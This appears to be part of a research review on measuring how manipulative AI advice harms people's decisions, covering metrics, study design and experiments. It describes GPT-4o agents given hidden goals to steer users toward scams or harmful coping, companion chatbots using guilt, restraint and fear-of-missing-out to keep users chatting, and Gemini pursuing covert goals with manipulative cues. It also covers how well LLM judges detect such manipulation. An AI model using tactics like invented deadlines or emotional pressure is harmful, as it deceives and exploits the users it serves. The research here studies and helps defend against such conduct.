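In another of the experiments, 20 students judged medical decisions. The researchers asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of this experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the story. A decision to have a heart operation with an 8% risk of death got better ratings when the operation succeeded. The difference was large, at 0.77 standard deviations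 in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. Among people who said outcomes should not count, it was 0.64 standard deviations.

All these participants judged strangers in short stories, and people may judge their own decisions differently. Baron and Hershey also accept that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew.

One partial solution is to ask about regret before the outcome is known. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality Was Associated with Poorer* asked people about their choice of screening test before the results came in, and argued that any regret was therefore more likely to reflect how they had decided. Surveying the borrower early would avoid most of the influence of later interest rates, but it could miss regret she would feel only after learning that the deadline was false.

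### Decision quality

A researcher can also judge a choice by comparing it with the best one available at the time. Suppose a fixed-rate loan costs £60,000 over five years. A variable-rate loan costs £66,000 if rates rise and £56,000 if they don't, and the evidence that evening supports a 55% chance of a rise. The expected cost of the variable loan is

0.55 × £66,000 + 0.45 × £56,000 = £61,500.

Someone who cares only about expected cost should therefore choose the fixed-rate loan. Choosing the variable loan means an expected loss of £1,500, however rates change later.

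*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies this approach to people who receive recommendations from an AI. Its benchmark is the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. People can fall short of it by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. The framework estimates these losses separately, which would be useful for studying manipulation. For example, if false urgency makes people accept every recommendation more readily, their losses should come mainly from following the AI too often.

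The best choice depends on what the person wants, so a borrower who hates uncertainty may sensibly pay extra for a fixed rate. The *Ottawa Decision Support Framework (ODSF) Decisional Needs Coding Manual* (Hoefel, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) describes a good decision as one that is informed and matches the features the person values most. Before the conversation, a researcher could ask the borrower how much she values predictable payments, a low expected cost and the freedom to move house. A short quiz afterwards would show whether she understood the charge for leaving the loan early, and the researcher could then compare the loan she chose with the values she had stated. If the researcher asked about her values only afterwards, the assistant might already have changed them.

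On the Decisional Conflict Scale, which O'Connor (1993) describes in its *User Manual*, people report whether their choice feels informed and based on their values. These reports are simple to collect, but a user who was just told about a nonexistent deadline and believed it may feel very well informed.

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, uses "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Participants usually need to answer once on their own and again after seeing the advice, so researchers can see what the advice changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when either the person or the AI is wrong at the start.

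| | Person switches | Person keeps their answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Person wrong, AI right** | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| **Person right, AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Researchers summarise each row of the table with a ratio, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch when they are wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. If 70 of 100 people switch after correct advice and 40 of 100 keep their answer after wrong advice, the ratios are 0.7 and 0.4. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second.

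A single measure of accuracy can hide the difference between following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. People using one version of the interface followed correct advice more often than people using another (77% against 68%), but overrode wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). The first group was more accurate overall only because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right in 25% of trials and people had behaved the same way, the first group would have been less accurate than the second.

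These ratios have limited use for much of the advice people seek from chatbots because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out, personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. They also don't measure why someone followed good advice, so the heart patient who took his medicine because the nurse flirted with him would count as a success.

### Reversal on reflection

To measure reversal, a researcher offers the choice again after a delay or after telling the person how the adviser influenced them. For instance, a week after the borrower signs, the researcher might tell her that the lender never set a deadline and ask which loan she wants now.

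Some people change their minds after honest advice too, so the study needs a comparison group. If 12% of borrowers given a false deadline and 10% of honestly advised borrowers switch back after a week, the false deadline can account for only about two percentage points of the 12%.

A more serious problem is that people tend to keep what they have, even when they would not choose it again. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hurried borrowers would prefer the variable rate once they learned that the deadline was false. If switching back means paying a charge and filling in forms, perhaps 40 of them will do it. The study would then record a 4% reversal rate, although 20% of the borrowers would choose differently if they were choosing for the first time.

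The researcher can reduce this inertia by waiving the charge and asking everyone to choose again, with neither loan selected in advance. The researcher can also estimate the inertia by preselecting the current loan for a random half of the borrowers and seeing how many more of them keep it than in the other half. Without steps like these, a low reversal rate is weak evidence that people are content with their choice.

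Disclosure can push people in the other direction. A borrower who learns that the assistant lied may cancel a good loan because she is angry. To find out how much anger matters, the researcher could give all borrowers the facts about the loan, including that the offer was open for two more weeks, and tell only some of them that the assistant invented the deadline to hurry them.

### Belief accuracy

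Researchers commonly score a probability forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Before talking to the assistant, the borrower thinks there is a 0.5 probability that rates will rise. Afterwards she thinks it is 0.9, and rates do rise. Her score improves from (1 - 0.5)² = 0.25 to (1 - 0.9)² = 0.01, so the conversation seems to have made her belief much more accurate.

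But suppose the evidence available that evening supported a probability of only 0.55. If rates had not risen, a forecast of 0.9 would have scored 0.9² = 0.81. Her expected score weights both possibilities by their probability:

- At 0.5, it is 0.55 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.25.
- At 0.9, it is 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.81 = 0.37.

By this standard, the conversation made her belief worse, and she was lucky that rates rose. A measure of belief shift would record a move of 0.4 either way.

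The general formula shows why. If p is the person's probability and q is the probability that the evidence supports, the expected Brier score is

q(1 - q) + (p - q)².

The first term, 0.2475 here, is uncertainty that nobody could have removed that evening. The second is the penalty for departing from the evidence, which rose from 0.0025 to 0.1225 when the borrower moved from 0.5 to 0.9. Because the second term is smallest when p equals q, people who want the best expected score should report what they believe. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, used a payment rule of this kind with 257 medical students, who gave probabilities for diagnoses before and after seeing advice from GPT-4.

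It is often hard to know q. For interest rates, a researcher might use market prices or the average forecast of a panel of economists, but both can be wrong. Khanna and colleagues had a better benchmark because they knew that the AI was right in 73.4% of cases. If such an AI is equally reliable for two diagnoses, someone who thinks they are equally likely should give the one the AI favours a probability of about 0.73. The researchers compared the students' revised probabilities with a calculation of this kind and found that students who saw the AI's explanations trusted it more than its accuracy justified.

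Some beliefs can be scored without this difficulty because the answer is already settled. If the borrower was 95% sure that the offer ended at midnight, and it didn't, her Brier score is 0.95², or about 0.90, and later interest rates can't change it. For questions about the future, researchers need many unrelated forecasts. If 100 people moved from 0.5 to 0.9 on 100 such questions, and the evidence supported 0.55 for each, about 55 of the events would happen and the average score would be close to 0.37.

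An inaccurate belief does not always lead to a worse decision. If a fixed-rate loan costs £60,000, the borrower should take it whether she thinks the chance of a rate rise is 0.55 or 0.9. But at 0.9 she expects the variable loan to cost £65,000, so she would also accept a fixed-rate loan at £63,000, which is £1,500 more than the variable loan's expected cost if the chance is really 0.55. Whether the false belief harms her finances therefore depends on what the lender charges for the fixed-rate loan.

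### How false flags hide a real difference

Once researchers have a measure of harm, they can test a label's predictive validity, which is how well it predicts an outcome measured separately. The simplest test compares how often people regret their decisions after flagged and unflagged conversations. A weak result is hard to interpret because the manipulation may have been harmless or the label may have been wrong.

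In this example with invented numbers, 1% of conversations are manipulative. An LLM judge flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. People later regret their decision after 10% of manipulative conversations and 5% of others, so the true difference is five percentage points. For simplicity, the example assumes that regret depends only on whether the conversation was manipulative, not on whether the judge flagged it.

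Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative, and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900.

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total | Expected cases of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 198 | 278 | 8 + 9.9 = 17.9 (6.4%) |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 | 2 + 485.1 = 487.1 (5.0%) |

About 29% of flagged conversations (80 of 278) really are manipulative, a share called the positive predictive value. The other 71% have the ordinary regret rate of 5%, which lowers the average for the flagged group. Researchers would therefore see a difference of about 1.4 points instead of 5.

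A smaller difference takes many more people to detect. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two groups of equal size with regret rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)².

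The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values, which depend on the chosen significance level and power. With perfect labels and rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. With the judge's labels, the rates are 6.44% and 5.01%, and the formula gives about 4,100 per group. Since the judge flags fewer than 3% of conversations, researchers would have to screen roughly 150,000 to find 4,100 flagged ones, even if everyone answered the survey.

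A team that didn't allow for false flags might survey only 430 people per group. It would then have about a 15% chance of detecting the difference, and could easily conclude that manipulation does no harm.

Reducing the number of false flags would help much more than catching the remaining manipulative conversations. If the judge caught all 100 but still wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the observed difference would rise only to about 1.7 points. If it still caught 80 but wrongly flagged just 0.2% of the rest, the difference would be about 4 points, and about 640 people per group would be enough. Researchers could reduce false flags by having people check the flagged conversations before sending the survey.

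Developers can easily overestimate a judge's usefulness if they test it on a set in which half the conversations are manipulative. On such a set, the same judge would have a positive predictive value of about 98%, because there would be far fewer honest conversations for it to flag by mistake. These figures also depend on who decides which conversations are manipulative. As described earlier, trained human raters often disagree, so some of a judge's apparent mistakes may be the raters' own errors.

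### Other reasons why flags and regret might go together

In the example, flagged and unflagged users were otherwise alike. In practice, an assistant might use more emotional language with someone who is anxious or in debt, and a judge could flag that language. The same person might also be more likely to regret decisions, whoever advised them. This is confounding, where a third factor affects both the label and the outcome.

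Confounding can make regret differ between flagged and unflagged conversations even if manipulation does no harm. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 users are anxious and regret 15% of their decisions, while the other users regret 5%. The judge flags 6% of conversations with anxious users and 2% of conversations with other users.

- Of the 280 flagged users, 120 are anxious. The expected number with regrets is 18 + 8 = 26, or 9.3%.
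- Of the 9,720 unflagged users, 1,880 are anxious. The expected number with regrets is 282 + 392 = 674, or 6.9%.

The 2.4-point difference is larger than the one real manipulation produced in the previous example, but it disappears when researchers compare anxious users only with other anxious users and calm users only with calm ones.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that vulnerable people report more regret. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors following* surveyed 3,408 men an average of 16.5 years after surgery and found that those with depressive symptoms had 2.3 times the odds of regretting it. Depression might have made the men more prone to regret, or regret might have contributed to their depression. A study of AI advice could avoid this ambiguity by measuring mood before the conversation.

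Confounding can also hide harm. A model may pressure a user only when the user resists its first suggestion. Suppose 60 of 100 borrowers agree straight away to fix their interest rate, and the assistant never pressures them. The other 40 refuse, so it invents a deadline, and 10 of them give in. All the unflagged borrowers fixed their rate, but only a quarter of the flagged ones did. The deadline looks counterproductive, although it led 10 people to fix who would otherwise have kept their variable rate.

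The right comparison is between borrowers who faced pressure after refusing and those who refused but faced none. Asking everyone about their plans before the conversation would help only partly, because people with the same plans can differ in how stubborn they are. Researchers could deal with this by deciding at random, when someone refuses, whether the assistant should press further or accept the answer.

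Random assignment is necessary mainly for claims about cause. A company can use a label that predicts regret to find users who may need help, even if anxiety explains the whole connection between the label and regret. But in that case, removing manipulative tactics from the model would not reduce regret, so the label's ability to predict regret is a poor reason to expect a safer model to leave people better off.

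### The minimum design

A study needs at least three features to show that a label predicts harm.

The raters or LLM judge labelling a conversation should not know what happened to the person afterwards. They should see the conversation only up to the person's decision, so that later expressions of regret cannot affect the label. Researchers should fix the definition of manipulation and the cutoff for a flag before they look at any outcomes. Otherwise, they could try several cutoffs and report the one that worked best.

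Researchers need to compare flagged users with similar users who were not flagged. If 6% of flagged users regret their decision, that figure means little without the rate in the comparison group. Both groups should have made the same kinds of decision over the same period, so that borrowers who signed before a rise in rates are not compared with people choosing a holiday. Unflagged conversations are plentiful, so researchers can survey more of them. In the earlier example, surveying four unflagged users for every flagged one would reduce the number of flagged users needed from about 4,100 to about 2,800. People should also check a random sample of the unflagged conversations for manipulation that the judge missed.

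Researchers could measure outcomes outside the transcript through a survey, a second offer of the choice, or records such as loan cancellations. A transcript shows regret only if the user returns and mentions it. Follow-up surveys can miss people too. Hirtsiefer and colleagues got answers from 82% of their patients a year after surgery, but chatbot users may feel less obliged to reply. If the people who lost money are the least willing to answer, the survey will underestimate the harm, and researchers would need financial records to find out by how much.

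## Experiments that assign people a manipulative adviser

The three experiments here used random assignment, which avoids the confounding described in the previous section. They measured different outcomes: choices between options the researchers had ranked, ratings of belief, and how long people kept chatting after saying goodbye. All three measured people only in a single session.

### Choices with a best option set in advance

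Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recruited 233 adults through the Chinese app WeChat and the study-recruitment site Prolific. Each person worked through three scenarios. About half faced shopping decisions about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The rest faced personal problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

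Each scenario had a request from an imaginary user and four possible answers. In the purchase scenarios, one product met the user's needs within budget. The other three were an over-budget product with needless features, one with a low initial price but a subscription that eventually cost too much, and a suspiciously cheap one, available only by pre-order, that represented a scam. In the personal problem scenarios, the best answer was to take practical steps and seek support, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

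Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-4o:

- The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. Its prompt offered 100 points if the user came to prefer that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.
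- The strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal and points, plus a list of eleven psychological strategies that included false urgency, guilt and invented expert opinion.

| Change in first choice | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
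| Personal problems: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These are percentages of decisions, and each person made three. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but its results section and detailed table agree on the ones above.)

The researchers counted switches from one harmful option to another as moves to a harmful option, so not all of these moves were for the worse. People's final choices are more informative. Including people who preferred a harmful option throughout, about 85% of purchase decisions ended with a harmful option as the top choice after talking to the manipulative agent, compared with 52% after talking to the neutral one. For personal problems, the figures were 63% and 34%. Before the conversations, the two groups had similar ratings for the best option and similar ratings for the promoted option, so the manipulative agent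 had large effects.

Oddly, half of the purchase decisions ended badly even with the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have biases of its own. Some people may also have given slightly different ratings the second time by chance. A group with no adviser would have helped show how often that happens.

Harmful shifts were no more common with the added strategies. However, each manipulative group made only 114 purchase decisions. The difference between the groups was about two percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points even if we treat every decision as independent. The strategies could therefore have increased harmful shifts by ten points without the increase being detected.

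The manipulative agent could also use tactics without the list. It had instructions to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities and to select a strategy before each reply, and GPT-4o can produce flattery or false urgency without a definition of either. The result therefore shows that a list of strategies added little to a prompt that already asked for manipulation, but we can't infer from it how an agent with the same goal would have done if it had argued honestly.

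When asked for their general impressions, 23 of the 154 people who had one of the two manipulative agents (15%) commented on ulterior motives. In the purchase scenarios, 5 of the 38 people with the manipulative agent did so, as did 11 of 38 with the strategy-enhanced agent and none of the 40 with the neutral agent. For personal problems, the numbers were 3 of 37, 4 of 41 and 1 of 39, in the same order. Others may have been suspicious without writing it down, since the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

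The scenarios were hypothetical, which limits what the study can show about harm. Nobody lost money by choosing the scam, and someone spending their own savings might have looked harder at a product with almost no reviews. The researchers also decided which options were harmful. Their standard is reasonable for the purchases because the imaginary user had a stated budget and requirements, so the measure is close to decision quality, although the goals weren't the participant's own. The standard is weaker for the personal problems because it relies on research about which ways of coping tend to help, and a particular person might sensibly want to complain about a friend for an evening before doing anything else.

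After the study, the researchers explained which options were best and why. They did not ask participants to choose again, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds.

### Beliefs with no agreed answer

The Hidden Puppet Master experiment by Shen and colleagues used six versions of GPT-4o. Each version had a harmful hidden goal, a prosocial one or none, and either tailored its replies to a profile of the participant or kept them generic.

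In the four versions with a hidden goal, the software randomly picked three tactics for each reply: an emotional appeal, one that exploited how people process information, and one that used social pressure. GPT-4o could use one of them or none. The two versions without a hidden goal had instructions to set out pros and cons and let the user decide.

Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, both before and after the conversation. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

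The average change of 15.8 points does not measure the effect of manipulation, because it includes participants with a neutral assistant and ignores direction. If one person moves up by 20 points and another moves down by 20, the average change is 20 even though the net movement is zero. The median change was close to zero. Shen and colleagues report a standardised effect size of 0.148, which implies a net movement of only about three points. Some changes probably cancelled out, since the harmful and prosocial goals could move people in opposite directions.

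It is more useful to compare the direction in which beliefs moved. People whose assistant had a harmful goal were more likely to move towards the harmful belief, with an odds ratio of 2.01. The paper describes this as "twice as likely", but doubling the odds does not double the probability. If 40% of the comparison group moved towards the harmful belief, an odds ratio of 2.01 would mean that about 57% of the harmful-goal group did, whereas "twice as likely" would mean 80%. The comparison group may also include people whose assistant had a prosocial goal. If so, the ratio partly reflects prosocial assistants moving people away from the harmful belief, and a comparison with the neutral assistants alone would give a smaller ratio.

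"Harmful" here means that the belief suited the hidden goal. Some people may invest too little, so moving towards the investment statement could benefit them. After revealing the hidden goal, Shen and colleagues asked participants whether it was morally wrong, but did not ask them to rate their beliefs again. The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by contrast, has people re-evaluate the advice at that point.

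### What transcripts reveal about the assignment and the belief change

Shen and colleagues knew which instructions each assistant had, so they could check whether raters could tell the difference. On a scale from 1 to 5 for pursuing a hidden goal, human annotators gave conversations with a hidden goal an average of 4.54 and neutral ones 1.42. The LLM judge's averages were 2.17 and 1.17, which are in the right order but much closer together. A study that flagged conversations scoring 4 or more would catch most of the goal-driven ones using the human ratings, but would miss most of them using the judge's.

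The correlation of 0.57 between the judge's ratings and the human ratings is also imprecise. It comes from fewer than 20 conversations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. When the human annotators labelled individual replies, they agreed on which tactic a reply used only 55% of the time.

Among the existing detection methods, only a general rating of persuasiveness clearly correlated with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was just 0.137. But this was a hard test for a manipulation detector, because it counted change in any direction. Someone who saw through a sales pitch and moved 20 points away from it counted the same as someone who moved 20 points toward it.

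Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the starting rating. Predicted and actual changes in rating correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and adding the participant's personality and background made no consistent difference.

The predictions were poor despite these respectable correlations. GPT-4o's were off by 14.3 points on average, and Llama's by 16.6. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of just under 16 points, the size of the average change, so Llama did worse than that. The models also had each person's starting rating, and someone who starts at 95 can move down a long way but hardly up. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the limits of the scale rather than the dialogue.

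### Staying after saying goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measures whether a chatbot can keep someone in a conversation after they have said they are leaving.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with each of six apps and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. They then used replies of the kinds they had found in an experiment with 1,161 American adults.

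Each participant talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. One was a polite goodbye. The other five were manipulative:

- a hook that exploits the fear of missing out, in which Jessie wants to say "one more thing" before the user goes
- a role-played physical restraint, in which Jessie grabs the user's arm
- pressure to respond, in which Jessie complains about not getting an answer
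- a complaint that the user is leaving too soon
- a plea based on emotional neglect, in which Jessie exists only for the user and needs them to stay.

Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye did.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the replies and answered, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they would stop using the app. The table shows their answers beside the behaviour of the people who had actually chatted.

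| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Readers rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but only physical restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond clearly made them more inclined to stop using the app. The fear-of-missing-out hook, which kept people longest, did not clearly do so. A company that watched only for users threatening to leave would miss the most effective tactic. The comparison is weakened because different people supplied the two kinds of data and the second experiment used a curter neutral reply. What people say they would do with an imaginary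 app may also differ from what they do with a companion they have talked to for months.

De Freitas and colleagues also had the people who chatted with Jessie rate how they had felt when the reply arrived, to test which feelings might explain the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out hook. Anger was linked to more messages and more words, but not to more time, which fits people sending a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, and neither did guilt, perhaps because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Participants gave these ratings after they had finished chatting, so the extra conversation might have influenced what they remembered feeling.

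The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied at least once to a manipulative message. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, but one person who received the restraint message asked, "Are you threatening me?" That person would appear engaged if engagement were measured only by the number of messages sent.

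It is hard to say how much harm this did. The farewell was a scripted part of the procedure that appeared when time was up, so participants did not necessarily want to leave. Staying another minute and a half is also a small burden, and the researchers paid participants for the extra time, though they did not announce this in advance. The same tactics might affect a lonely teenager much more if they were used every night, but testing that would require a different study.

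### Manipulative tactics and bad advice come together

Random assignment shows that the agents' instructions as a whole made a difference, but not which part of them did. Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agent tried to influence people by underhand means and also recommended a bad product. Their neutral agent did neither, and was instructed to help the user find the best product. If people usually follow a chatbot's recommendation, the first group would have made worse choices even if its agent had been honest about why it preferred the bad product.

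The same problem arises with the invented mortgage. An adviser gives one borrower a false deadline and recommends a fixed-rate loan that doesn't suit her. Another borrower gets an honest comparison and a recommendation for a loan that suits her. If the first borrower ends up with the wrong loan, the deadline may have rushed her into it, or she may have just trusted the recommendation.

Each of the other experiments holds either the goal or the tactics constant. Shen and colleagues used the same tactics for harmful and prosocial goals, so comparing those groups isolates the effect of the goal. De Freitas and colleagues compared five tactics for keeping the user talking, so the differences between those groups come from the tactics. But they didn't test a version in which Jessie openly said it would be nice to talk for longer and that the user was free to go. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model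 a covert goal with or without instructions to use manipulative cues, though a model with a covert goal may use such cues without being told to.

What is missing is an adviser that recommends the worse option by honest means.

### A factorial design

A factorial experiment varies two things independently, so that every combination occurs. Here the researcher would randomly assign both the quality of the advice and how the assistant presents it. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of borrowers in each group who end up with an unsuitable loan.

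| | Honest methods | Manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** | 20% | 15% |
| **Bad advice** | 45% | 60% |

An experiment with only a neutral and a manipulative adviser would find a difference of 40 percentage points, between 20% and 60%. In the full table, bad advice alone accounts for 25 of those points, because the figure rises from 20% to 45% even when the assistant is honest. Adding manipulative tactics to the bad advice accounts for the other 15. When the advice is good, the same tactics reduce the share of unsuitable loans by five points, because they push more people towards a suitable one.

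With results like these, how well a manipulation label predicts harm would depend on how often manipulative assistants give bad advice. If manipulative and honest assistants both give bad advice half the time, 37.5% of manipulated borrowers and 32.5% of the others end up with an unsuitable loan, so the label is a weak predictor. If 90% of manipulative conversations but only 10% of honest ones contain bad advice, the figures are 55.5% and 22.5%, and the label predicts harm well even though the tactics are no more effective.

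If a developer in the second case used the label to train away the manipulative tactics but left the bad advice in place, the share of unsuitable loans among those borrowers would fall from 55.5% to 42.5%, which is still far above 22.5%. Most of the harm would remain, and nobody could use the label to find it because the conversations would no longer be labelled manipulative.

The honest adviser with bad advice is the hardest of the four to build, because an assistant that knows a loan is unsuitable and recommends it anyway is arguably not honest. Researchers could withhold a fact from the model, such as the charge for leaving the loan early, so that the worse loan looks better. The assistant can then recommend it openly and answer questions truthfully. The manipulative version would get the same incomplete information, plus instructions to use pressure. Raters who don't know which version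 they are reading should check that the honest versions avoided manipulative tactics.

The experiment would also need a group with no adviser. Without it, researchers could tell whether manipulative advice was worse than honest advice, but not whether people would have been better off working the problem out alone.

The number of participants needed depends on which comparison matters. By the formula in the previous section, detecting the difference between 45% and 60% takes about 170 people in each group, while detecting the difference between 20% and 15% takes about 900. A study large enough only for the first comparison could easily miss the benefit of manipulation in a good cause, which would make the tactics look more uniformly harmful than they are.

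Because talking people into unsuitable mortgages would be unethical, researchers could give participants a sum of money to spend in a simulated loan market, pay them according to how well their choice fits goals they stated beforehand, and make up any losses at the end. The stakes would be small, but participants would be choosing for themselves rather than for an imaginary user.

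## Experiments that count manipulative cues and compare them with what people did

Akbulut and colleagues carried out roughly half of this design. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, with or without instructions to use manipulative cues, and recorded what people believed afterwards and what they did with small sums of money. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 participants in total.

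### Two prompts and a set of flip cards

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. About a third learned from six flip cards, with no AI involved. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which tried to move them towards one of two options. The goal-plus-cues prompt told the model to pursue its goal with specific manipulative cues. The goal-only prompt left out the cues and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

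The opinions and the decisions that followed depended on the subject:

- In public policy, people rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and give up some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and invest an extra $1 in the strategy they had chosen.
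- In health, people chose between two supplements, one of which was more effective but riskier. They could then ask to speak to a health adviser and swap part of their bonus for a short trial.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements. No donation or investment took place, but participants learned this only at the end.

People who began on the opposite side of the scale from the model's goal counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint. Everyone else counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the goal, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. These cutoffs exclude a lot of movement, such as a change from 5 to 45, even though a change from 49 to 51 counts as a flip.

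The flip cards were also one-sided, giving, for example, six arguments for a policy and none against it. Comparing Gemini with the cards therefore shows how much more persuasive it was than a short partisan text. Only a comparison of the two prompts can show what the manipulative cues added.

### Counting the cues

The eight cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt their environment, including other people and institutions such as the news media.

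Some of the definitions could also cover honest advice. The definition of false urgency mentions pressure that emphasises a limited timeframe but does not require the deadline to be false. If the borrower's lender really were withdrawing its offer at midnight, an adviser who stressed the deadline could get the same label as one who invented it. Advice to doubt what an institution says can also be honest, because people sometimes ought to doubt it.

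The LLM judge was right on 94.8% of the clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It was right on 57.3% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Human raters confirmed about 70% of its flags in that set. The set had no replies that were clearly free of manipulative cues, so the judge is probably more accurate on ordinary replies.

Experts also labelled a few of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and -0.046 between the experts and lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues infer that the judge applies a more stable definition of the cues than lay people do. That may be true, but an alpha of 0.15 is still very low agreement.

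The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on that topic. The judge flagged cues in 30.3% of replies under the goal-plus-cues prompt and 8.8% under the goal-only prompt. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt.

Neither figure estimates how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use, where it would not normally have a covert goal. In simulated conversations where the model's instructions were simply to help the user decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies. Google DeepMind (2026) also says in its post about the research that the work demonstrates general capabilities and does not test safeguards.

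### More cues, similar results

If cues make a model more persuasive, the goal-plus-cues prompt should have influenced more people. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Goal only | Goal plus cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** strengthened belief | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Flipped belief | 31 | 46 | 49 |
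| Signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Flipped belief | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Flipped belief | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Took trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In public policy, the cue instructions more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two prompts. Across all three subjects, only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief measures in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict whether the model succeeds. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that a list of psychological strategies did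 not increase harmful shifts.

All three exceptions come from topics other than public policy, the only topic in which anyone counted the cues. We can assume that the instructions increased cues in those other topics too, but we don't know by how much.

The health results may also have little to do with cues. The goal-only model was worse than the flip cards at strengthening people's preferences, and participants found it less helpful, more repetitive and less knowledgeable (2.8 against 3.3 out of 5) than the goal-plus-cues model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety guardrails on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. The cue instructions might have helped mainly by making the model less tedious to talk to.

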